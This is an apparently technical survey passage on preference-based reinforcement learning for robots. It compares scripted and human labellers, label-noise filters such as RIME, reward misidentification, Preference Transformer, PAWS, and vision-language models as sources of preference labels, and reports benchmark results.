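The smoothness penalty discourages rewards that are large or change abruptly from one step to the next. Comparisons constrain only a path's total reward, so a network can fit them with erratic rewards at individual steps, and the policy trains on those individual rewards. The penalty requires no human effort, and with it in place, the reasons did not make annotators any more likely to choose the paths.

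## B-Pref: scripted teachers in place of people

Most of the label counts in the previous sections came from programs, not people. Programs answer instantly and for free, which matters because researchers repeat each experiment many times. In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on four tasks with six kinds of scripted teacher, using ten runs for each combination. Their smaller budget for robot-arm tasks was 10,000 labels per run. At that budget, testing one algorithm on one robot-arm task would take 600,000 answers, and people would need 500 to 830 hours to give them.

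A scripted teacher also makes the result easy to score, because researchers can measure it with the same hidden reward that the teacher's labels are based on. When a person supplies the labels, researchers have no exact measure of what that person wants.

Earlier studies mostly used a program that never made a mistake. Lee and colleagues built the B-Pref benchmark, which makes the program's answers imperfect in controlled ways, and researchers still use its methods. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users with different priorities and uses B-Pref's scheme to alter 16% or 28% of their labels.

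### How the teacher answers

The program receives two segments of *H* steps each and follows this procedure:

1. If neither segment's total reward reaches a threshold, it skips the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold, it answers that the segments are equally good.
3. Otherwise, it picks segment 1 with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

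4. With probability ε, it reverses its answer.

The rationality constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the larger *G*. The teacher picks at random when β is 0, follows the Bradley-Terry formula when β is 1, and always picks the larger as β goes to infinity. The discount γ controls how much more weight the teacher gives to later steps. All steps count equally when γ is 1, but when γ is 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry 65% of the weight.

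The perfect teacher has infinite β, γ = 1 and ε = 0, and it never skips questions or declares ties. Each of the other five differs from it in one way: one is noisy (β = 1), one is short-sighted (γ = 0.9), one makes errors (ε = 0.1), one skips questions, and one declares ties. The thresholds for skips and ties are 10% of the current policy's average total reward over a segment. If a policy earns 600 in a 1,000-step attempt, a 50-step segment averages 30, so the threshold is 3.

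Suppose that in segment A, the Walker robot walks for 30 steps, earning a reward of 1 per step, then falls and earns nothing for 20 steps. In segment B, it lies on the ground for 30 steps, earning nothing, then gets up and earns 0.8 per step for 20 steps.

| Teacher | *G* for A | *G* for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 16 | always A |
| Short-sighted | 1.2 | 7.0 | always B |
| Error-prone | 30 | 16 | A 90% of the time |
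| Noisy | 30 | 16 | A, except about once in 1.2 million |

The noisy teacher makes mistakes almost only on close pairs. If the gap were 1 instead of 14, it would be wrong 27% of the time. The error-prone teacher is wrong equally often on easy and hard pairs. The short-sighted teacher's answer is wrong according to the hidden reward, but a person might well agree with it, because a robot that ends on its feet is in a better position to keep walking.

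### How far performance fell

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with their PPO version of the 2017 method, and gave both the same exploration phase and way of choosing questions. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially with the robot arm. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the perfect teacher and from those that skipped questions or declared ties, but they often did poorly with the noisy and error-prone teachers.

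*RIME* reports scores for PEBBLE with most of these teachers. The figures for Walker and Quadruped are returns, with a maximum of 1,000, and those for the arm tasks are success rates:

| Task | Labels | Perfect | Ties | Skips | Short-sighted | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
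| Button Press | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% | 37% | 20% | 16% |

These are averages of five runs, and the Hammer runs varied so much that small differences there mean little. Short-sightedness in the teacher clearly hurt performance only on Walker. Reversing 10% of the labels more than halved the score on Quadruped, and reversing 20% ruined performance on Button Press.

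Ties and skips appear to have helped on Quadruped, and Lee and colleagues found the same. Ties may help because they show that the gap between two segments is small, whereas a forced choice shows only which segment is better.

On Walker with the error-prone teacher, Lee and colleagues tried a correction for random answers, similar to the one used in 2017, but it barely helped. They also compared asking more questions early in training, asking more later, and asking the same number throughout, and found no large difference in most tasks.

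Wrong labels can also change which algorithm looks best. SURF, RUNE and MRN are extensions of PEBBLE meant to save labels. Metcalf and colleagues tested all four with a perfect teacher and measured average returns relative to SAC of 0.55 for SURF, 0.57 for MRN and 0.46 for both RUNE and PEBBLE. In *RIME*'s experiments with wrong labels, PEBBLE beat all three extensions on all six tasks when scores were averaged over five error rates up to 30%. On Walker, PEBBLE scored 692 and SURF scored 211. SURF adds labels that the reward model itself generates, which may amplify the effect of any mistakes.

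### Filtering out wrong labels

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE for labels that strongly contradict the reward model's prediction. These labels are probably wrong, because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions.

Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most 0.5. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. The opposite answer has a probability of at most 0.39, so any wrong label has a loss of at least 0.93. RIME estimates this minimum loss for wrong labels from the largest loss among the labels it used in the previous round, then adds a margin because unfamiliar movements also raise the loss. The reward model trains on labels with losses below the resulting cut-off. RIME reverses and uses labels with losses above 6.9, to which the model gave a probability of less than 1 in 1,000, and leaves out the labels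 in between.

This filter would work badly with an untrained reward model, so RIME first trains the model to predict PEBBLE's novelty bonus. On Walker, with 1,000 labels of which 30% were wrong, RIME scored 741, compared with 457 without this initial training and 431 for PEBBLE.

With the same numbers of labels as in the table above, RIME achieved these scores:

| Task | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
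|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press | 100% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer | 47% | 41% | 2% |

RIME therefore tolerates error rates of about 20%. At 30%, it did no better than PEBBLE on Quadruped and Hammer. Doubling the number of labels at that error rate raised its score on Walker to 741 and on Button Press to 80%. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) instead gives more credit to the moments in a clip that seem most important. On Window Open, it did better with 20% wrong labels than PEBBLE did with no wrong labels.

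More labels help less at higher error rates. With 45% of labels wrong, RIME scored 164 on Walker with 1,000 labels and only 313 with 10,000. The amount of information in the labels explains why. The one bit that an evenly balanced question can provide shrinks quickly when some answers are wrong at random:

| Wrong labels | Bits per label | Labels needed to match one perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
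| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 138 |

At a 45% error rate, 10,000 labels contain at most as much information as 72 perfect ones.

People's disagreement with a reward formula differs from random error. Five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 labels for Hopper's backflip, and nearly 40% of their answers contradicted an expert's formula. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips, although it had failed on Cheetah with 1,000 labels and 40% random errors. The students probably applied a somewhat different standard consistently. In two datasets of a robot hand handling a pen, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* found that human labels contradicted the true reward on 55% and 60% of pairs, more than random guessing would produce.

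RIME's filter is less suited to errors that follow a pattern. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with scripted teachers whose errors depended on what the clips showed. One teacher made more errors when the clips were similar. A reward model can learn such a pattern and start to predict the wrong answers, which then have a low loss and pass through the filter. In most settings, methods without a filter did better than RIME. On Walker, however, RIME performed better with errors linked to the size of the robot's torques than with random errors.

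### Fine-tuning a policy with wrong labels

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) applies a similar idea to DPO, which has no reward model. It fine-tunes diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them over several steps into a robot action. Demonstrations can give such a policy several ways to do a task, such as passing obstacles on the left or the right. Fine-tuning on the labels then trains it to favour one.

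Under each label, the policy should favour one action over another. If training tries to satisfy every label, a few wrong ones can rule out the policy people want. RoDiF instead allows for a set share of wrong labels. With 100 labels and an allowance of 30%, the policy only needs to satisfy any 70 of them.

The table shows how often the fine-tuned policies behaved in the preferred way on five simulated tasks:

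| Task | Before fine-tuning | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Pushing blocks | 20% | 68% | 75% | 66% |
| Sorting blocks | 23% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| Aligning a box | 82% | 90% | 89% | 86% |
| Stacking blocks | 26% | 52% | 43% | 41% |

Performance fell only slightly on most tasks, though on sorting it was low even with correct labels. On the obstacle task with 30% wrong labels, three other methods related to DPO reached 71% (CPO), 58% (IPO) and 21% (SimPO). CPO reached 69% with no wrong labels, so RoDiF's advantage over CPO did not come from handling wrong labels better.

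Vatsa and colleagues made the test easier than it would be with people. On the first two tasks they chose the allowance knowing the true error rate, setting it to 30% when 20% of labels were wrong and 40% when 30% were. A laboratory using human labels would have to estimate the rate. A program also generated the labels by pairing every trajectory that showed the preferred behaviour with every one that did not, then reversing some labels at random. Each trajectory appeared in many pairs, most of them correctly labelled, so the correct labels could outweigh the wrong ones. A person who misunderstood what a trajectory showed would probably misjudge it in every pair.

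### When perfect labels teach the wrong reward

A reward model can fail even if every label is correct. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained expert policies on the true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of their actions with random ones to get a mixture of good and bad trajectories. For each task they took 40, 120 or 324 of these and labelled every pair according to the true reward, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 labels. At 3 to 5 seconds per label, a person would need 44 to 73 hours to label the largest set.

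They then trained a reward model on each set, and a policy on each reward model for a million steps. They tested the models on 1,770 pairs from other trajectories. Success rates are averages of three runs:

| Task | Labels | Correct on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 94% | 4% | 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 97% | 10% | 83% |
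| Feeding a person | 780 | 89% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding a person | 52,326 | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 780 | 87% | 0% | 97% |
| Scratching an itch | 52,326 | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies higher than the successful ones, so the reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the failures. On Reacher with the largest set, the failing policy scored 45 under the learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.

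In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon to a person's mouth, so the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. The reward model also received the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which was negative in front of the face and positive behind it. In most trajectories, the spoon approached from the front. If three clips end with the spoon at −20 cm, −10 cm and 0 cm, a reward that increases with position ranks them correctly, but it gives an even higher score at +20 cm, behind the person's head. The policy learned to move the spoon behind the head.

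On Reacher, the training trajectories contained a slight correlation between fast joint movement and high reward. The reward model learned to reward speed a little, and the policy exploited this by folding the arm and spinning much faster than in any training trajectory. Performance improved greatly when the researchers removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds.

Scratching has a more complicated reward. The tool must touch the right place, move far enough from the last point of contact and not press too hard. The reward model did not learn this combination even when it had all the necessary measurements. Adding an input that indicated whether a successful scratch had just happened greatly improved performance.

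In all three cases, the labels were correct but the trajectories covered too little behavior. A ranking of spoon movements in front of the face cannot show that moving the spoon behind the head is bad. The labels also contain less information than their number suggests. If a perfect teacher prefers A to B and B to C, its answer about A and C adds nothing. The 52,326 labels amount to a ranking of 324 trajectories, which contains at most about 2,240 bits.

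Simple rewards are less vulnerable. The true reward for HalfCheetah, a running robot, depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. The learned reward was roughly correct with 7,140 labels or more.

In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues collected labels on the policy's new behaviour, which should help because a person who sees the spoon behind the head would object. They repeatedly added ten trajectories from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and the old ones, and trained the reward model and policy a little further. After 50 rounds, performance was still poor. Many other experiments that collect labels during training have succeeded, including those with PEBBLE, but this result shows that new labels may not quickly correct a reward model that has already learned the wrong pattern.

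A teacher that mislabelled less than 3% of pairs led to much worse policies, even though the reward models still did well on test pairs. Accuracy on test pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether a learned reward is safe to optimise.

### The missing reward

Researchers ask people to compare clips because the task lacks a good reward function, but a scripted teacher needs such a function to compare them. It can therefore label clips only for tasks where an engineer could train the policy on the reward directly.

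B-Pref also treats any answer that contradicts the hidden reward as a mistake, even if the answer would correct a flaw in that reward. The person who taught Walker to use both legs was correcting such a flaw. *RIME* argues that an algorithm that works with several kinds of imperfect teacher is more likely to work with people, but it also calls for simulated mistakes that are more like human ones.

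Scripted teachers are still useful for comparing algorithms, because every algorithm learns from a teacher that follows the same rule. The comparison should include imperfect teachers, since PEBBLE's extensions looked better than PEBBLE only when the labels were correct.

The label counts also give a rough lower bound on how many labels human teachers would need. With 10,000 perfect labels, PEBBLE still fell far short of SAC on Sweep Into, so people who sometimes make mistakes would probably need more than 10,000 to teach it that reward. This bound applies only if people are trying to convey the same reward through the same kind of answer, which was probably not true for Ant in 2017.

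We can learn more about human teachers from failures with perfect labels than from successes. Reacher's reward model failed even with 52,326 correct answers, so hiring more careful annotators to label the same clips would not have helped.

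## Preference Transformer: human labels, scripted labels and task rewards on the same data

Human and scripted labels are hard to compare while a robot is still learning, because different labels lead to different policies, and the human and the script soon have different clips to label. Offline learning avoids this because every policy trains on the same recorded trajectories. Researchers can add rewards to the recordings from the environment, or from a model trained on human or scripted labels, and run the same algorithm each time. Any difference in the results then comes from the reward or from chance.

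*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared human labels, scripted labels and task rewards on twelve simulated datasets. Four come from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal, four from the Hopper and Walker robots, and four from an arm that lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. The learning algorithm was implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values only for actions in the data and copies the actions that turned out better than expected.

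The Hopper and Walker data came from policies trained on the environment reward, and in two of those datasets half the data came from experts. The comparison therefore shows how well labels pick out good behaviour that is already in the data, but not whether they could have guided a robot to discover it.

### A reward that depends on earlier steps

The standard reward model scores each step on its own and adds up the scores. Kim and colleagues doubt that people judge clips this way, because an earlier event can change how a later one looks, and a few striking moments can decide the answer. Their model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the plain sum for each clip with

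$$W = \sum_t w_t\, r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is a reward that depends on everything in the clip up to step *t*, and $w_t$ is the weight of that step, which depends on the whole clip. The weights in a clip add up to 1. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, computes both the rewards and the weights.

Suppose one clip shows an ant walking quickly towards the goal for 90 steps, with a reward of 1 per step, then lying on its back for 10 steps at −2 each. A second clip shows an ant walking slowly, with a reward of 0.5 per step. If all steps have equal weight, the clips score 0.7 and 0.5, so the model gives the first clip the higher chance of being preferred, even though the ant fell. If the 10 steps on its back carry half the total weight, the first clip scores −0.5, and the model gives the second a 73% chance of being preferred. In the trained model, the weights rose sharply at moments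 such as a turn towards the goal or a fall.

Some goals can't be expressed without including the robot's earlier movements. When a Hopper robot is upside down during a double backflip, its current position does not show whether it is in its first or second rotation. In a separate experiment that let the robot practice anew, Hopper learned double backflips from 300 human labels with Preference Transformer, but not with the standard reward model.

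The weights are used only to fit the labels. The policy trains on $r_t$ alone, computed from the most recent 100 steps, and takes only the current state as input. Kim and colleagues tried adding some history to that input, the previous step's reward, but the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 on Hopper and Walker. They suspect this happened because IQL's settings were tuned for policies without history.

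### How close human labels came to the task reward

The table gives averages over eight runs per dataset. For AntMaze and locomotion, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the arm, the figures are success rates. The LSTM is an older type of network that also uses history but weights every step equally.

| Tasks | Human labels per dataset | Task reward | Preference Transformer | LSTM | Standard reward model |
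|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 100 or 1,000 | 58.8 | 49.4 | 24.3 | 20.2 |
| Hopper and Walker | 100 or 500 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 62.4 |
| Robot arm | 100 or 500 | 78.6 | 74.7 | 68.7 | 72.8 |

Preference Transformer nearly matched the task reward on locomotion and came fairly close on the arm tasks. Most of its shortfall on AntMaze came from one of the two large mazes, where it scored 19.6 with 1,000 labels, compared with 44.4 for the task reward. In the medium mazes, it scored within four points of the task reward with 100 labels.

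Most of the standard model's shortfall on locomotion also comes from a single dataset, Hopper's "medium-replay" data, which records everything a policy did until it was partly trained. The standard model scored 11.6 on it and Preference Transformer scored 84.5. On the other three locomotion datasets, the standard model averaged 79.4 and Preference Transformer averaged 83.5.

Kim and colleagues report that labelling took at most ten minutes per dataset, except for the large mazes and the Hopper and Walker datasets that include expert data, which took one to two hours. Some of these times are hard to believe. Ten minutes for 500 labels is 1.2 seconds per label, but each clip lasts three seconds. The locomotion datasets with expert data had only 100 labels each, so an hour or more is at least 36 seconds per label. The paper may have swapped the times for the two kinds of locomotion data. One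 to two hours is plausible for the 1,000 labels in a large maze, given the 2017 contractors' pace.

The researchers did all the labelling themselves, arguing that control tasks need expert labellers and that crowd workers' answers can be noisy. They also judged the finished AntMaze policies, without knowing which reward had produced each one, and favoured those trained with Preference Transformer. This is evidence that the method can learn what its designers wanted, but little evidence of how it would work with labels from other people.

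### Labels from a program

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with an error-free scripted teacher:

| Tasks | Standard model, human labels | Standard model, scripted labels | Preference Transformer, human labels | Preference Transformer, scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 26.3 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| Hopper and Walker | 62.4 | 79.6 | 83.7 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 77.3 | 74.7 | 77.6 |

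On locomotion, Preference Transformer led by 21 points with human labels but made almost no difference with scripted ones, so testing only with scripted labels would have missed the improvement. The averages also don't show how results differed between mazes. In the two large mazes, the model scored 42 and 20 with human labels, but 23 and 45 with scripted ones.

Kim and colleagues found high disagreement between the human and scripted labels on all tasks. This fits the earlier studies of drone flight, backflips and pen handling, where people contradicted a reward formula on roughly 40% to 60% of pairs.

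In one AntMaze pair, the person considered which way the ant was heading, which the script ignored. In another, the script picked the ant closer to the goal even though it had flipped over, while the person picked the one still on its feet. The people had been given written instructions to mark down an ant that had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer. So some of the disagreement comes from different rules, as with Ant in 2017, and an engineer could have added direction and falls to the script.

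Two sets of labels can disagree this often and still produce policies with similar scores, perhaps partly because an offline policy stays close to the recorded behaviour, which can be good enough to hide flaws in the reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) checked for this by replacing the reward with zero or with its average. It kept only tasks where this cut performance by more than 20%, because only there could good results be credited to a good reward. Kim and colleagues report no such check, and their arm data consist of human demonstrations, which a policy could simply copy.

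### Parity is hard to reproduce

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, reran Preference Transformer as a baseline. On three locomotion datasets they used the same human labels and the same offline algorithm as Kim and colleagues, but the results were quite different:

| Average over three datasets | Task reward | Preference Transformer |
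|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| An and colleagues | 97.4 | 79.1 |

Scores on two of the three datasets varied widely between runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Even so, a gap that was close to zero in one laboratory was 18 points in another.

An and colleagues' method trains a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer and uses the predictions to label many more recorded pairs. It then moves the policy's actions closer to those in the preferred clips, without using a reward model. Across six locomotion datasets, the method averaged 78.8, while IQL averaged 67.8 with Preference Transformer's reward and 82.7 with the task reward.

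They also tested scripted labels, with which their own method and Preference Transformer with IQL performed about as well as with human labels. But when Preference Transformer used a different offline algorithm, conservative Q-learning (CQL), scripted labels gave much worse results than human ones. They concluded that the two kinds of label should not be treated as interchangeable. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, however, the standard model did worse with human labels, so neither kind is always easier to learn from.

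An and colleagues left out AntMaze because of a bug. The recordings assume a new random goal in every attempt, but the simulator always uses the same one. When they corrected the simulator, the average score of IQL with the task reward fell from 61 to 7. Kim and colleagues compared rewards with the same bug present, so their AntMaze scores are weak evidence about navigation in general.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, ran a larger comparison with about 100 paid crowd workers, none of whom had a background in robotics research. These are averages over nine locomotion datasets, with three runs each:

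| Offline algorithm | Task reward | Standard model, scripted | Transformer, scripted | Standard model, crowd | Transformer, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |

With IQL, the algorithm Kim and colleagues used, the transformer did slightly worse than the standard model on both crowd and scripted labels. With TD3BC, which adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions, the transformer scored 20 points higher than the standard model on crowd labels and 11 points lower on scripted ones. The standard model's failure on AntMaze did not recur either. In the four mazes that both studies used, the standard model averaged 51.7 with crowd labels and IQL, close to the 52.9 achieved with the task reward.

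Hopper's medium-replay data again had a large effect on the averages. With crowd labels, the standard model scored 87 on it and the transformer 23, roughly the reverse of Kim and colleagues' result. Without this dataset, the transformer would have been slightly ahead on average. With CQL and scripted labels, both models scored about 2 on it. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reached 95 in that setting, matching the task reward, by changing only the reward model. The near-zero scores therefore came from how the models used the labels, and more labels might not have helped.

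Crowd workers can follow a rule reliably if they get enough guidance. In a simulated driving task, Yuan and colleagues gave workers five worked examples and threw out labels from those who did badly on a set of expert-labelled pairs. The remaining labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. Because the filter selects for agreement, this figure reflects the procedure more than how people would judge the clips without guidance.

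### From 50 labels to 500

The number of labels an offline method needs depends heavily on the task. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a standard reward model with IQL needed roughly 50 to 100 labels to match the task reward on Hopper and Walker, but about 1,000 on Meta-World's arm tasks. With ten labels, it averaged 65 on locomotion and 31% success on the arm tasks, while the task reward gave 94 on locomotion and 71% success on the arm tasks. The paper's method extended the ten labels to tens of thousands of unlabelled pairs and reached 93 on locomotion and 68% success on the arm tasks. A program supplied the labels for all but one of these datasets.

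*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem as the smoothness penalty used for the simulated vehicle. Labels constrain only a clip's total score, but the policy usually trains on the scores of individual steps. Suppose a clip has two steps and a total score of 2. Step scores of 1 and 1 fit the labels as well as 3 and −1, but the second pair would teach the policy to avoid an action that may have been fine.

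PAWS uses only the totals. It learns a score *A* for each clip from the labels, then trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, giving every step in a clip the same weight:

$$\text{weight} \propto e^{A/\lambda}$$

As λ grows, the policy goes from copying only the best clips to copying all of them about equally. PAWS sets λ so that weighting the clips has the same effect as using about 10% of them, or 30% on locomotion.

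For each task, Taranovic and colleagues recorded four policies, from poor to expert, saved from one SAC training run. A program labelled each pair of clips by choosing the one whose actions the expert was more likely to take. The table gives average success over ten Meta-World tasks and ten runs. Behavioural cloning needs no labels, and IPL and CPL learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

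| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels | Lead over cloning at 50 | Lead over cloning at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 46.2% | 57.3% | – | – |
| IPL | 45.7% | 59.8% | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| CPL | 42.9% | 67.6% | −3.3 | 10.3 |
| IQL with a learned score | 48.9% | 70.7% | 2.7 | 13.4 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% | 3.9 | 16.2 |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8% | 78.3% | 4.6 | 21.0 |
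| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% | 5.4 | 20.9 |

Cloning still improved by 11 points, because each extra comparison added two clips to the training data, which grew from 100 clips at 50 comparisons to 1,000 at 500. IPL gained 14 points, so most of its improvement probably came from the extra clips. At 50 comparisons, no method was much better than cloning, and two were worse.

On locomotion, the scores are returns with 50 and then 500 labels. The last column shows the best recorded policy, which SAC had trained on the environment reward:

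| Task | IQL with a learned score | Preference Transformer | PAWS, simple network | Best recorded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 567 → 847 | 505 → 784 | 707 → 882 | 935 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,029 → 1,031 | 945 → 968 | 810 → 1,450 | 2,499 |
| Hopper | 397 → 571 | 500 → 552 | 512 → 637 | 788 |
| Walker | 116 → 947 | 150 → 726 | 235 → 1,023 | 1,093 |

The two baselines barely improved on HalfCheetah with ten times as many labels. This is probably because each clip came from a single policy, so good actions mostly appear alongside other good actions. More labels help confirm which policy is better, but they add little information about which actions made it better. A method that relies on the scores of individual steps therefore can't make full use of the extra labels.

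An experiment by Taranovic and colleagues also supports this explanation. They trained policies on the same kind of learned score, but used it one step at a time. With 500 labels, average success on Meta-World fell from 78% to 67% with the simple network and 63% with the transformer. When they kept the scores learned from 64-step clips but weighted shorter pieces, performance also fell, from 78% at 64 steps to 64% at 8.

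PAWS benefits from this kind of data. If a clip contained both a skilful grasp and a clumsy drop, PAWS would copy both with the same weight, and Taranovic and colleagues expect step-by-step scores to work better in that case. They did not train an offline policy on the task reward. The best recorded policies offer only a rough comparison, because they were trained by interacting with the simulator and PAWS was not. With 500 labels, PAWS with the simple network reached 94% of those policies' return on Ant and Walker, 81% on Hopper and 58% on HalfCheetah.

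Ten people who were not among the researchers also gave 50 labels each on two arm tasks. At 3 to 5 seconds per label, that is about three or four minutes of work per task. The table shows the average success of policies that each trained on one person's labels:

| Method | Button Press | Door Open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 44.7% | 73.6% |
| CPL | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| IQL with a learned score | 53.2% | 64.0% |
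| Preference Transformer | 55.2% | 76.9% |
| PAWS, simple network | 56.2% | 86.0% |

PAWS scored only one point higher than Preference Transformer on Button Press but led clearly on Door Open. CPL and IQL, trained with human labels, did worse there than behavior cloning, which used none.

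## Vision-language models and edited videos as sources of preference pairs

Most labels in the experiments so far came from people, who take several seconds per answer, or from scripted teachers, which need the environment reward. A vision-language model needs only images from the two clips and a sentence such as "open the drawer", and outputs which clip fits the sentence better. Some recent work edits videos so that the edit determines which version is better, and no model has to judge them. For example, a video of a drawer opening is labelled better than the same video with its last part played backwards.

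### How a model compares two clips

The cheaper method uses an embedding model, such as CLIP or LIV, which converts an image or a sentence into a list of numbers. Its training on captioned images gives a picture and its caption similar lists. The reward for a step is the cosine similarity between the list for the task description, *T*, and the list for the camera image at that step, $I_t$:

$$r_t = \frac{T \cdot I_t}{\lVert T \rVert\,\lVert I_t \rVert}$$

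A program adds up these numbers over each clip and marks the clip with the larger sum as preferred, just as a scripted teacher does with the environment reward.

These scores are rough. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) plotted LIV's score along expert recordings of a door opening and a drawer closing, and the score followed the robot's progress only loosely. On eight Meta-World tasks, policies trained only on rewards from LIV or DecisionNCE, a similar model, had no meaningful success.

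The other method is to ask a large generative model. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, sent Gemini the first, middle and last frame of each clip with a description of the task. They first prompted it to describe and compare the clips, then used a second prompt to turn the reply into a choice or a tie. Using more frames made queries much slower. Even with three frames per clip, 10,000 comparisons took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds each, which is about as long as a person takes. The model spares people the work of comparing clips, but it is faster than a person only if many queries run at once.

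Gemini's answers were also less reliable than a careful person's might be. Excluding ties, 19% to 31% of its answers contradicted the true labels, depending on the task. Three frames can miss a brief slip, and video frames don't show how hard a gripper is squeezing.

Models do better when they compare clips than when they score them one at a time. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TrustRoboReward*, had GPT-5 mini do both, for robot videos and for answers to questions about the videos. In 20% of pairs, its scores ranked the two items in the opposite order from its direct comparison. For every model they tested, comparisons correlated better with human ratings than scores did.

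They therefore kept the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose four videos have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, but the comparisons rank the first video above the fourth. The method replaces both conflicting scores with their rounded average, which gives 3, 1, 5 and 3. A small model trained on the corrected data agreed with human annotators on 83% of video pairs, about the same as GPT-5 mini. RoboReward-4B, a model of the same size trained only on scores, agreed on 58%.

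### ROVED: the model answers first

Ghosh and colleagues' method, ROVED, combines a cheap embedding model with an oracle, their term for a source of more reliable answers. It builds on PEBBLE and works as follows:

1. After a short exploration phase, the oracle answers 250 comparisons. These train the reward model and adapt the embedding model to the task.
2. Every 3,000 environment steps, the program draws 128 pairs of 50-step clips, and the embedding model labels them all.
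3. RIME's filter keeps labels with a low loss under the reward model and reverses those with a very high one. RIME would leave out the rest, but ROVED treats them as uncertain.
4. The oracle answers up to 32 of the uncertain pairs, and its answers train both models further.

The pairs that ROVED treats as "uncertain" and sends to the oracle are mostly ones on which the reward model and the embedding model contradict each other, not ones that look like ties. If the reward model gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.69. With a cut-off of 0.93, as in the earlier example of RIME's filter, ROVED would keep the embedding model's label for that pair.

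ROVED adapts the embedding model by training a small network on top of its text part and another on top of its image part, leaving the original weights unchanged. These networks learn from the oracle's answers and from a task that needs no labels, predicting the robot's action from the images before and after it. Without the action-prediction task, success rose at first and then fell. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the fall to the oracle's answers covering only the clumsy movements of early training, which made the embedding model less reliable as the policy improved. Performance also fell late in training when they did not adapt the embedding model at all.

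On most of the eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many oracle labels. It needed 63.5% fewer labels on Button Press, 67% fewer on Sweep Into and 80% fewer on Drawer Open. With equal numbers of labels, it also did better than SURF and MRN, which extend PEBBLE. These results are averages of five runs.

ROVED matched the performance that PEBBLE reached on limited label budgets. To set those budgets, Ghosh and colleagues looked for the smallest number of labels with which PEBBLE succeeded more than half the time. Their results therefore show that the embedding model can replace many oracle labels at that level of performance, but not how many labels it would take to match a policy trained on the environment reward.

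The oracle was almost certainly a program. Ghosh and colleagues say it can be a person or a large model, but they describe no annotators for the main experiments. In one comparison, PEBBLE used 25,000 labels per run. At 3 to 5 seconds per label, a person would need 104 to 174 hours to label five runs. The reductions are thus in scripted labels. People might find the disputed pairs harder to judge than a program does, as they did in Hejna and Sadigh's user trials.

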